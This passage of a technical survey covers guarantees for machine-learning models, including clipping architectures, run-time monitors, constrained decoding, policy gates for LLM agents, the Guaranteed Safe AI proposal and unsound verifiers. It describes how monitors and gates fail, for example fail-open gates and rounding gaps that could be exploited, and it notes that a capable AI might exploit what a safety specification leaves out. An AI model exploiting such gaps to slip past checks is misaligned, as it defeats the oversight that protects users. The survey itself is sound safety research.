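An output layer corrects one output at a time, so it can't by itself enforce a rule that compares two applicants. SMiLE, by Francobaldi and colleagues, can enforce such rules over the whole domain and works with large networks of many kinds. It adds two small models l and u to a large network h. In the simplest case, the complete model is

f(x) = g(max(l(x), min(u(x), h(x)))),

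where g is linear. The small models set a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the complete model clips the large network's value to that range.

A solver looking for a counterexample ignores h and lets the clipped value be anything between l(x) and u(x). The real value always lies in that range, so if no value in the range breaks the rule, the complete model doesn't either. The solver only has to analyze l, u and g, however large h is.

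Training alternates between finding pairs of inputs that break the rule and adjusting the weights. A final phase ignores accuracy and repeats the search and repair until the solver proves that no such pair is left. If the phase ends without a proof, SMiLE returns only an upper limit on the size of the violation. The guarantee therefore depends on a successful search as well as on the structure. The solver found a proof for every model in Francobaldi and colleagues' tests.

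For exact monotonicity, however, the large network contributes nothing. The solver may choose two identical applicants and take the upper limit for one and the lower limit for the other. The second then seems to score less than the first unless the two limits are equal. In a model that passes this test, the limits are therefore equal, and the score depends only on the small models. Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine functions of a single input, such as x + 2·sin(0.6x), which small models can fit fairly well. A credit model with many inputs would be a harder test.

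Rules with a tolerance leave the large network some freedom. In one test, the classifier had to recognise zeros among handwritten digits and keep its raw score from moving by more than ε when each pixel changed by up to δ. If an image's raw score is further than ε from the decision threshold, no such change can alter the answer. With δ = 0.1, SMiLE's answers were correct and certified in this way for 90.57 percent of images. CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that offers only local guarantees, reached 99 percent.

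SMiLE's figure is also less impressive than it sounds. About nine in ten digits are not zeros, so a model that always answered "not zero" would do about as well. With δ = 0.01, SMiLE reached 97.57 percent, well above that baseline. It took 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

In the fairness tests, a change in race alone could move the model's output by no more than ε. The models were more accurate than those of an earlier method, CertiFair, and generally about as fair or fairer. A smaller ε gives more protection. For reoffending, the strictest model used ε = 0.2, so a change in race could move a borderline probability from about 47.5 to 52.5 percent. For law school admission, ε went up to 5, which would allow a move from 8 to 92 percent, so a certificate at that level is valid but offers almost no protection.

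### Fairness preserved during training

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to guarantee exact individual fairness, the property that FairQuant checks. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair. Such a network is much easier to find than an accurate one that can be proved fair, since a network that gives everyone the same answer is fair. When earlier researchers ran the verifier Fairify on 25 existing classifiers, it proved 19 unfair and none fair, and left six undecided.

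Training then has to preserve fairness. Each time the program uses a person's record, it keeps the true sensitive attribute with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with another value. Zhang and Sun choose the probability so that, on average, the updates do not favour any value of the attribute. They report that the resulting models are accurate and fair in tests, and that this training is much faster than certified training.

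The mathematics supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. The main theorem states that after one update the network "is expected to be individually fair", and its proof relies on approximations that hold for small changes. In a later proposition, "expected" is omitted and the result is described as guaranteed, even though a zero average doesn't mean that each update is zero.

Suppose a model computes the score v·x + w·s, where s is 1 or −1 depending on the applicant's sex, and w starts at zero. If the program picks s by a fair coin toss, the average update to w is zero, but the update from any particular batch usually isn't. If w becomes 0.001, two applicants who differ only in sex get scores 0.002 apart. If x varies continuously, the decision for some borderline applicants then depends on their sex.

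Zhang and Sun also calculate how large a batch must be to make large deviations unlikely. This gives the method something like a statistical guarantee about its updates, but it doesn't certify the finished network. To certify the network, the developer would have to run a verifier on the final weights, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. As with the age rule, leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs satisfies the definition exactly.

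### Differential privacy

The random replacement in Zhang and Sun's method is an old technique called randomised response, and it does give an exact guarantee of another property, differential privacy. A procedure M is differentially private with budget γ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^γ · P(M(D′) is in S).

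No result can then reveal much about any one person. Suppose a survey asks borrowers whether they have ever defaulted, and a program records each true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. Each recorded answer is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so γ = ln 3, or about 1.1. This short proof covers every borrower and every observer, whatever the observer already knows.

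This reduces accuracy. If 10 percent of borrowers have defaulted, about 30 percent of the recorded answers will be "yes". The surveyor can correct for this, but needs about nine times as many borrowers to get an equally precise estimate.

An audit can't replace the proof. An auditor can run a procedure many times on each of two datasets and compare how often each result occurs. If one result is clearly more than three times as frequent on one dataset as on the other, the claimed budget is wrong. Finding no such result doesn't prove the budget is right, because another result or pair of datasets might still exceed the limit.

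The implementer has to check that the program uses the procedure as the proof assumes. If the program draws ten new random answers from the same borrower's record and releases them all, the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3^10, or 59,049, even though each answer on its own would pass the audit.

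## Checking or correcting each output before it is used

A developer can also add a small program that checks each output before it is used, without proving that the model itself satisfies the constraint. If an output violates the constraint, the program blocks, repairs or replaces it. The guarantee then applies to the whole system, and its proof doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### Why the model needs no proof

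Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, and let C(x, y) be a check that passes only if the output y obeys the rule. Let b(x) be a fallback output. The system returns

F(x) = f(x) if C(x, f(x)) passes, and b(x) otherwise.

The proof that F satisfies the rule has two cases. If the check passes, the output satisfies the rule because the check is sound. If the check fails, the system returns b(x), which the developer has already shown to satisfy the rule for every x. Neither case depends on f, so the proof still holds whenever f is retrained, and it also applies to a vendor's model whose weights are secret.

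Suppose a model proposes loans, and the lender never wants monthly repayments to exceed 40 percent of a borrower's monthly income. The system can check each proposal by dividing the repayment by the income. If the model proposes monthly repayments of $1,500 for someone who earns $3,000 a month, the system can send the case to a loan officer, lower the repayments to $1,200 (similar to what a projection layer does), or use a simple formula to set the loan instead.

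Kong, Zhang and Liu recommend explicit checking or solving when developers can state the rule exactly, when checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and when violations have serious consequences. For example, a program can find a clash in a finished timetable almost instantly, but producing a good timetable may take a long search.

The check relies on correct inputs. If a borrower overstates their income, the system will approve repayments they can't afford. Kong, Zhang and Liu describe the same limit in NeurASP, a system that uses a neural network to read Sudoku digits from images and a logic program to solve the puzzle. The finished grid always follows the Sudoku rules for the digits the network reported, but the network may have misread one.

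### The need for a safe fallback

Blocking an output without replacing it is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A loan application can wait a day for a loan officer, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air to wait for a decision. A replacement output has to be ready in time and obey the rule in every situation where the original might fail the check.

A good fallback can hide a bad model, because a system whose check rejects every output never breaks the rule, even though it does nothing useful. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* with a planner that may break a limit in at most 5 percent of its decisions. In one situation, a cautious plan never breaks the limit and earns a reward of 0.8, while standing down earns 0.3. But the planner doesn't know the plan's violation rate, and needs 59 trials without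 a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 5 percent. A planner that is blocked whenever it approaches a risk may never collect those trials. In that case it stands down every time, and its perfect safety record looks the same as that of a planner that had no acceptable plan to find. Anyone judging such a system should therefore ask how often it used the fallback, as well as how often it broke the rule.

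Bagci and colleagues restrict their planner to a "certified set" of plans. In simulated air strikes, it was the only trained planner whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5 percent in every scenario. An unrestricted planner broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. However, a trained risk model determines which plans belong to the set, and an error in that model can admit a plan that breaks a limit. The simulation results are good statistical evidence, but they do not guarantee that every plan in the set stays within the limits.

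### Run-time assurance in control systems

Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance. One version is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to systems with deep learning. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee normally runs the system, and a monitor switches between it and a simple, safe backup controller. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

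*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness while turning an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The same design works when the unproved controller is a neural network instead of a human.

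A monitor that waits for a violation acts too late to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the constraint now from states in which the backup controller can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit the wall but can't avoid it. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with a = 6 m/s², that is 75 metres. If the monitor runs twice a second, the car covers another 15 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to trigger braking as soon as the wall is less than 90 metres away.

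This calculation involves the car and its brakes, but not the network that drives it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. The proof does depend on the model of the car. On ice, a might be 1.5, which makes the stopping distance 300 metres, so a monitor that brakes at 90 metres would brake too late.

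A cautious backup also limits what the main controller may do, because the monitor must intervene before the system leaves the region where the backup provably works. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge that region in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by computing it for the current conditions and switching between several backup controllers. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

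The aviation standard *ASTM F3269-21* covers such designs for unmanned aircraft with complex functions such as machine learning. It has not settled how to certify AI in aircraft generally. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report that assessed run-time assurance among other techniques, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

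### Monitoring a rule that compares two people

Monotonicity is harder to check this way, because no single score can violate it. The monitor can instead compare each decision with earlier ones. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a tool called Clemont that stores every input and output and raises an alarm when a new input is close to an old one but their outputs are far apart. Clemont uses only these inputs and outputs, so it can monitor networks with more than 350 million parameters, taking at most a few seconds per decision. It found many violations even in models trained to be robust. Gupta and colleagues also prove that a lack of alarms does not show that the model obeys the rule everywhere, since a violating pair may not have appeared yet.

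A lender could also correct each new score against its records. The score would have to be at least the highest already given to a poorer applicant with the same credit history, and at most the lowest given to a richer one. If the earlier scores satisfy the rule, these two limits never conflict, so clipping each new score to them ensures that the rule holds for every pair of actual applicants.

But the scores then depend on who applies first. If the applicant at (1, 1) applies first and scores 0.94, the applicant at (0.98, 1) can get no more than 0.94. If they apply in the opposite order, both get 0.98. This may satisfy a rule that protects only actual applicants, but the lender would struggle to explain it to someone whose score was 0.04 lower because they applied second.

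### COMET: comparing each applicant with everyone possible

COMET, the 2020 tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, removes the dependence on order by comparing each applicant with every possible one. For the credit network, it replaces the score with

fᵘ(x1, x2) = the largest value of f(t, x2) for t between 0 and x1.

This is the upper envelope of f. It gives each applicant the highest score that the network assigns to anyone with the same credit history and an equal or lower income. At (1, 1), the highest score occurs at an income of 0.98, so the envelope returns 0.98 instead of 0.94.

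To prove this, suppose applicant b earns more than applicant a and has the same credit history. Every score included in a's maximum is also included in b's, and adding scores to a set can't lower its maximum. So b's score is at least as high as a's, whatever f is.

With several monotonic features, the search has to vary them all together. If it varied only one at a time, an applicant at (3, 5) might take a high score from (3, 3), while an applicant at (7, 5) could not, because (3, 3) differs from (7, 5) in both features. The second applicant could then end up with the lower score despite being better off.

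The credit network's whole envelope has a short formula, min(x1, 1.98 − x2). Sivaraman and colleagues think a compact description is impossible in general, so COMET computes the envelope only at the input being scored. It writes the ReLU network as a logical formula, holds the applicant's other features fixed, and uses a solver to find the highest score among applicants who are no better off.

A developer can also use a lower envelope, which gives each applicant the lowest score of anyone at least as well off. Applicants at x2 = 1 with incomes between 0.94 and 1 would all score 0.94. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. The lender has to use the same envelope for everyone, because mixing the two could give 0.98 to the applicant at (0.98, 1) and 0.94 to the better-off applicant at (1, 1).

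They tested COMET on four public datasets. The table shows the share of test points where the ordinary network broke the rule, and the mean squared error of each version (lower is better). The last column gives the error after also retraining on the counterexamples the solver found.

| Dataset and monotonic features | Points with a violation | Ordinary network | Envelope | Envelope after retraining |
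|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy: weight, engine size, horsepower | 54.7% | Error 9.33 | Error 9.63 | Error 8.81 |
| Boston house prices: crime rate | 16.5% | Error 14.37 | Error 14.02 | Error 11.07 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 98.9% | 85% correct | 85% correct | 86% correct |
| Income level: weekly hours | 19.6% | 84% correct | 84% correct | 84% correct |

The envelope alone therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all, even where almost every test point was part of a violation. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the table is better evidence that the guarantee does little harm to accuracy than that it improves predictions. Retraining alone removed an average of 62 percent of the counterexamples, so COMET still needs the envelope.

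Computing the envelope added a few seconds per prediction on the fuel-economy data. Searching the whole domain for the worst violating pair took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. The envelope is faster because one of the two inputs is already known and most features of the other are fixed. But the networks had only three layers of 12 or 16 units, and the time grew with network size. At three seconds each, a million applications would take one computer about 35 days.

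The guarantee also requires the solver to find the true maximum every time. If the solver stops early, an applicant may score less than someone poorer, so the lender needs a fallback for timeouts, such as making the applicant wait. The envelope also spreads some of the network's mistakes to other applicants. If the network wrongly gives 0.9 to an applicant with an income of 0.2, every richer applicant with the same credit history will score at least 0.9.

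### Language models: guaranteed form

Large language models are far too big for a proof over all possible inputs, and most of what people want from them, except the form of the output, is hard to write as a formula. Software that reads a model's answers usually needs them in JSON, a standard format of named fields and values. A schema specifies which fields must appear and what type of value each may hold.

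Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The decoder sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, rescales the other probabilities, and picks one of the remaining tokens. If generation runs to the end, the output must fit the schema, regardless of the model's weights.

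Removing invalid tokens can also change the output's meaning. Suppose a field called "approved" must be true or false, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "false" and 0.1 to "true". The decoder removes "yes", and "false" becomes the most likely token at 0.75. If the decoder picks it, the output satisfies the constraint but refuses approval, even though the model had given approval a higher probability.

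Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6 and 100 percent of the outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with constraints. The content often improved too, because some models had written prices as text and the decoder made them write numbers. But one model, told to search the web and then send an email, only did the search, which the schema allowed. Another did both, but the entire body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The set of tasks is small, though the failures are plausible.

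Larger models have the same gap between form and content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The best model got 83.0 percent of the values right on ordinary text, but 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, so "United States" gets no credit where the answer is "American".

A guarantee that outputs will fit a schema can also be unavailable when a developer most needs it. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time on extracting data from 35 long or complicated documents. The share of valid outputs fell from 51 percent with the schema in the prompt to 37 percent with the providers' own constrained modes, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. No model produced a valid output for a financial schema with 369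 fields. Developers can at least notice a rejected schema more easily than a wrong value in a valid record.

| Test | Outputs with valid form | Correct content |
|---|---|---|
| Chavan: Llama 3.2 1B with constrained decoding | 100% | 98.6% |
| Singh and colleagues: GPT-5.4, all sources | 99.3% | 79.8% of values, 46.9% of complete answers |
| Ferguson and colleagues: sports results, schema in the prompt | 90% | 12.5% of fields |

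The last figure somewhat overstates the errors, because a list of athletes counts as one field and a few wrong entries can make the whole field fail.

### Rule checkers for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by cancelling a booking or sending a payment. Its actions are easier to check than its prose because each action is a call to a named tool with specific values.

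Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that airline policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. They wrote four "gates", small programs that compare each proposed change with the database and a policy rule before it is made. One gate checks the fare, timing and insurance before a cancellation. If a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

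The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was correct every time it blocked a call. Another gate was correct only 5 percent of the time, so a simple, readable rule can still do more harm than good.

The gates also fail open, so the call goes ahead if a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid blocking legitimate work, but it invalidates the two-case proof, which requires the fallback whenever the check does not pass. A system meant to provide a guarantee has to block the call when a gate crashes.

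A gate has to keep a record of earlier calls if the rule covers more than one call. If a customer may transfer at most $10,000 a day, a gate that checks each call separately will allow two transfers of $6,000 in the same day.

### Translating language into logic

Turning the written policy into rules by hand is slow. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model drafts the rules and an ordinary program checks them. The finished gate runs without a language model, takes microseconds per decision, and relies only on what the user and the tools have reported, not on the agent's claims.

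The checking program found structural defects in 37 percent of the 79 draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of the 53 for a shop. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Another required the customer's permission just to look up a flight. After all the filtering, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained.

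Those few rules cut the share of the agent's changes that violated the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent at the airline (from 234 violations to 3) and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent at the shop. The remaining violations show that a gate can enforce its rules perfectly while the rules fall short of the policy.

The program that checks the drafts can detect a rule that refers to a missing tool or blocks itself, but not a workable rule that means something different from the original sentence. Even people may disagree about what a sentence means. Under a more permissive reading of the airline's clause on asking for confirmation, the agent's original violation rate was 36.8 percent instead of 66.3 percent. In a test with simulated attacks on a bank's customers, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before,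 which the policy allowed.

Automated reasoning checks, such as those Amazon offers for chatbots, extend this approach to ordinary answers. The developer translates a policy document into logical rules. For each answer, a language model uses the conversation to assign values to the variables in those rules. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

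Suppose a bank's policy lets customers borrow up to four times their income unless they have defaulted in the past five years. A customer who earns $50,000 mentions "some trouble with a loan a while back", and the chatbot offers $200,000. The solver correctly proves that the offer follows the policy if the translation records no recent default, and that it violates the policy if the translation records one. The result therefore depends on how a language model interpreted a vague phrase.

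Staff can review the translation of the policy once, before the system goes live, but nobody reviews the translation of every conversation. Gates on tool calls largely avoid having to translate the conversation, because the tool and its values are already structured data. A bank that wanted a real guarantee would therefore take the default from the customer's credit file, not the chat.

The rules also need testing. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a similar system for agents, describes its rules as an executable policy, not as a proof that the policy is complete. It recommends testing the rules on scenarios that someone else wrote, and deliberately introducing errors to see whether the tests catch them.

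### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees from bookings and payments to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the small example of the car and the wall, the braking formula is the world model and "don't hit the wall" is the specification.

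The main objection is that an accurate model and a correct specification are harder to produce than the proof. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems generally deviate from their models and that a large deviation invalidates the guarantee, as ice does for the car. Engineers know a great deal about brakes, but nobody has an equation for how a piece of advice will affect a patient or how a new product will affect an economy. The specification may be just as hard to get right as the model. Even a short airline policy yielded dozens of defective rules, and one clause had two reasonable readings. A formula for "no serious harm to people" will be much harder to write correctly. A capable system that searches for the best permitted plan may also exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

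Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers a range of possibilities instead of one best guess. If the monitor assumes that the braking rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, its guarantee also holds on ice. But the car at 30 metres per second must then start braking 315 metres from the wall, even on a dry road. For an open-ended task, the range of possibilities may be so wide that no useful action passes the check.

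Another reply is to start with narrow tasks. The F-16's recovery system has a specification that covers one kind of accident, and it saved a pilot without a general theory of harm. This reply is convincing for aircraft, power grids and similar systems, which engineers can already model well. Starting with narrow tasks does less to reduce the risks from a general-purpose assistant, because its users can ask for almost anything.

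Supporters also expect AI to help write the models and specifications, with people auditing the results. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept AI in this role for systems such as self-driving cars and drones, but only as an assistant. They want engineers to check that every generated specification is consistent, is linked to a stated requirement, and matches the system's observed behaviour. Better automated provers would speed up part of this work, but an auditor would still have to judge whether a consistent specification is the one people wanted.

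Research on these systems is still at an early stage. Zheng and colleagues offer an agenda rather than a finished system, and they list writing specifications and making abstract models accurate among the unsolved problems. In their design, a monitor and a verified backup controller keep the vehicle within its limits. The large model, which they don't propose to prove safe, helps to interpret sensor data and suggest plans.

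## Checking the certificate itself

A verifier is a large program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. If the verifier wrongly reports a violation, running the model on the alleged counterexample exposes the error. A false proof is harder to detect because someone has to find a real counterexample, which may be so rare that no search finds it.

### False proofs

In the 2023 verification competition, the team behind the Marabou verifier reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, a kind of image classifier. No other tool could refute any of the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou used (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, *SoundnessBench*, 2024).

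The organisers still use this set. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. The competition can't establish whether ACT's additional proofs are correct, because the set's designers removed most queries for which they could find a counterexample. They warn in the report by Ladner and colleagues that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

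Zhou and colleagues therefore built queries whose answers they knew in advance. They planted 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, using the following method:

1. Pick an input and a box of small changes around it, and choose a random point near the edge of the box.
2. Train the network to misclassify that point, but only narrowly, because a clear mistake would be easier to find.
3. At the same time, train it to classify the rest of the box correctly, using the worst inputs that a gradient search found in the last 300 rounds of training.
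4. Search the finished network with much stronger attacks, and keep the planted point only if they all miss it.

The resulting flaws are very small. In one network, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction. A sound verifier may refute such a query or run out of time, but it cannot prove it. Three of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested reported proofs of such queries.

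| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting ReLUs, 7 when splitting inputs | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting ReLUs, 4 when splitting inputs | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it does not support the transformers |

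The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. Both tools use a library that computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When it didn't, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. A lender that ran both tools as a cross-check before the library's developers fixed the bug would have learned little from their agreement. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors came from its link to an outside optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

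A tool can also avoid false proofs by proving very few queries. On the simplest type of network in the benchmark, PyRAT proved 25 percent of the queries without a planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved up to 45 percent.

The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 queries. Five tools each proved 14 queries. One of them, α,β-CROWN, also refuted 45, leaving only one unsettled. It received one penalty, and NeuralSAT received eight. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with AI, refuted 39 and received none. In the original tests, the verifiers together found fewer than half of the planted counterexamples. The best tools may have become much better at finding them, although the new version uses different networks.

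The organisers also penalise a tool that reports a violation without a valid counterexample, so a penalty doesn't always mean a false proof. One newcomer, Agate, received 955 penalties, and its developer blames many of them on a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

A tool can also be unsound without being penalised in the competition. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Yet in 2026 it reported 115 proofs on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and received no penalty there.

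### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

Running a counterexample through the network doesn't always settle a disagreement. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a rule on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that broke the rule with no tolerance when rerun, and then also accepting those that came within a millionth of breaking it.

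| Tool | Wrong answers with no tolerance | Wrong answers with a tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tools gave the same answers both times. All the additional errors are reported proofs that became wrong once a near miss counted as a counterexample, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

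Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem a verifier has to solve. For example, when both inputs to the credit network are capped at 0.99, its score never falls as income rises. Suppose the organisers let a counterexample exceed the cap by a millionth. With a credit history of 0.990001, an applicant with an income of 0.989999 scores 0.989999, while one with an income of 0.990001 scores 0.989995. This pair breaks the rule but lies outside the domain of the proof. If one tool proved the rule and another returned this pair, the organisers would have to accept both answers even though they contradict each other.

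The 2026 competition removed the tolerance on inputs, so a counterexample must now lie exactly within the domain. The organisers run it through the network with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the rule with no tolerance applied, the counterexample overrides any proof another tool has reported. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking the rule, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't count it against tools that reported a proof.

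This is a sensible compromise for a contest, though the reference software rounds its numbers too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may still be accepted or rejected depending on the details of the computation. A lender shouldn't accept a model that comes that close to violating the constraint. If a verifier finds such a case, the lender can retrain the model with a larger margin until rounding no longer affects the result.

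### The network in the proof and the program in use

Rounding also separates the network that a verifier analyzes from the program that scores applicants. A computer working in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can store only even numbers, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. The sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24

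is therefore 0 in single precision. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it is 1.

The order of the operations also matters. In single precision, a computer working from left to right gets 1 for 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, but 0 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, because it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. In some systems the order varies from run to run.

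Szász and colleagues use this to show that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network but unsound for the deployed one. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum above in the order 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. No rounding occurs, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1, which is correct in exact arithmetic. If the deployed program adds the numbers in the other order, it returns 0, which is outside the proven bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that in any environment that allows every order of addition, verifiers that rely on interval bounds fail this way on some inputs. They also prove that fixing the verifier's order by a simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, doesn't solve the problem.

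More precise verification doesn't solve it either, because the deployed program still rounds. Szász and colleagues also show that someone who knows the deployment environment can exploit this gap, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss it as harmless.

The gap can be large when engineers convert a model to a smaller number format. Suppose they store the credit network's weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI chips use. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the threshold of 1.98 becomes 1.9765625. With both inputs capped at 0.99, the second ReLU could never switch on before the conversion, but now it can. The converted network therefore breaks the rule, even though the proof for the original network was correct: at a credit history of 0.99, an applicant with an income of 0.986 scores 0.986, while one with an income of 0.99 scores about 0.980.

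### Closing the gap

One remedy is to keep the execution environment constant. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployed program that always performs the same operations in the same order, provided the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. The developer then has to keep the hardware, libraries and batch size unchanged, which can make the model slower to run and harder to update.

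Another remedy is to prove more than the rule requires, so that the rule still holds after rounding. In the version of the credit network that subtracts only 0.9 times each of its two extra units, the score rises by at least 0.1 for each unit of income. Suppose an engineer has shown that rounding changes any score by at most 0.000001. If two applicants' incomes differ by d, their exact scores differ by at least 0.1·d, and rounding can reduce that difference by at most 0.000002. The richer applicant therefore never scores less as long as d is at least 0.00002. If an income of 1 stands for $500,000, that is $10. The lender can round every income to the nearest $10 before scoring, and the rule then holds for the deployed program too.

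The engineer has to prove the limit on rounding for every order the computer might use. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, a standard bound on the error is about

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (the sum of their absolute values).

A unit that adds 100 terms whose absolute values total 10 is off by at most about 0.00006. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the formula gives an error bound of about 4, and the actual error is 1. The method therefore works well for networks with moderate weights and poorly for ones where huge numbers nearly cancel.

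A third remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units. Suppose the program stores the credit network's numbers in units of 0.0001. The threshold is then 19,800, and both inputs for an applicant at (1, 1) are 10,000. The score is 10,000 − 3·(20,000 − 19,800) = 9,400 units, or exactly 0.94. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the largest number the program can store. Multiplying two fractions still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit, which is why Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising route to proofs about deployed networks. The developer should verify the network after rounding its weights to the new units, because the lender will use the rounded network.

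### Proofs that a small program can check

An auditor does not need to trust a verifier that produces a proof a separate program can check. For ReLU networks, the proof can consist of simple sums. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such a system, in which the verifier may use fast, inexact arithmetic but must export evidence that a short program can check exactly.

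The basic piece of evidence is a Farkas certificate, which shows that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Take these two:

x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.5.

The second says that x is at least 1.5. Adding them cancels x on the left and gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no x satisfies both. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, and here both multipliers are 1. If the inequalities are A·v ≤ b and the multipliers are y, the checker makes three tests:

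1. No multiplier is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality.
2. yᵀA = 0, so every variable cancels.
3. yᵀb < 0, so the sum says that zero is at most a negative number.

A solver may take a long time to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

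For a network, each case the verifier splits off gets its own certificate. Suppose the lender wants to prove that the original credit network never gives a score of −0.01 or lower. The score is x1 when the second ReLU is off and 5.94 − 2·x1 − 3·x2 when it is on.

| Second ReLU | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −x1 ≤ 0; x1 ≤ −0.01 | 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.01 |
| On | x1 ≤ 1; x2 ≤ 1; −2·x1 − 3·x2 ≤ −5.95 | 2, 3, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.95 |

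In each row, the last inequality says that the score is −0.01 or lower. Both sums are false, so no such applicant exists.

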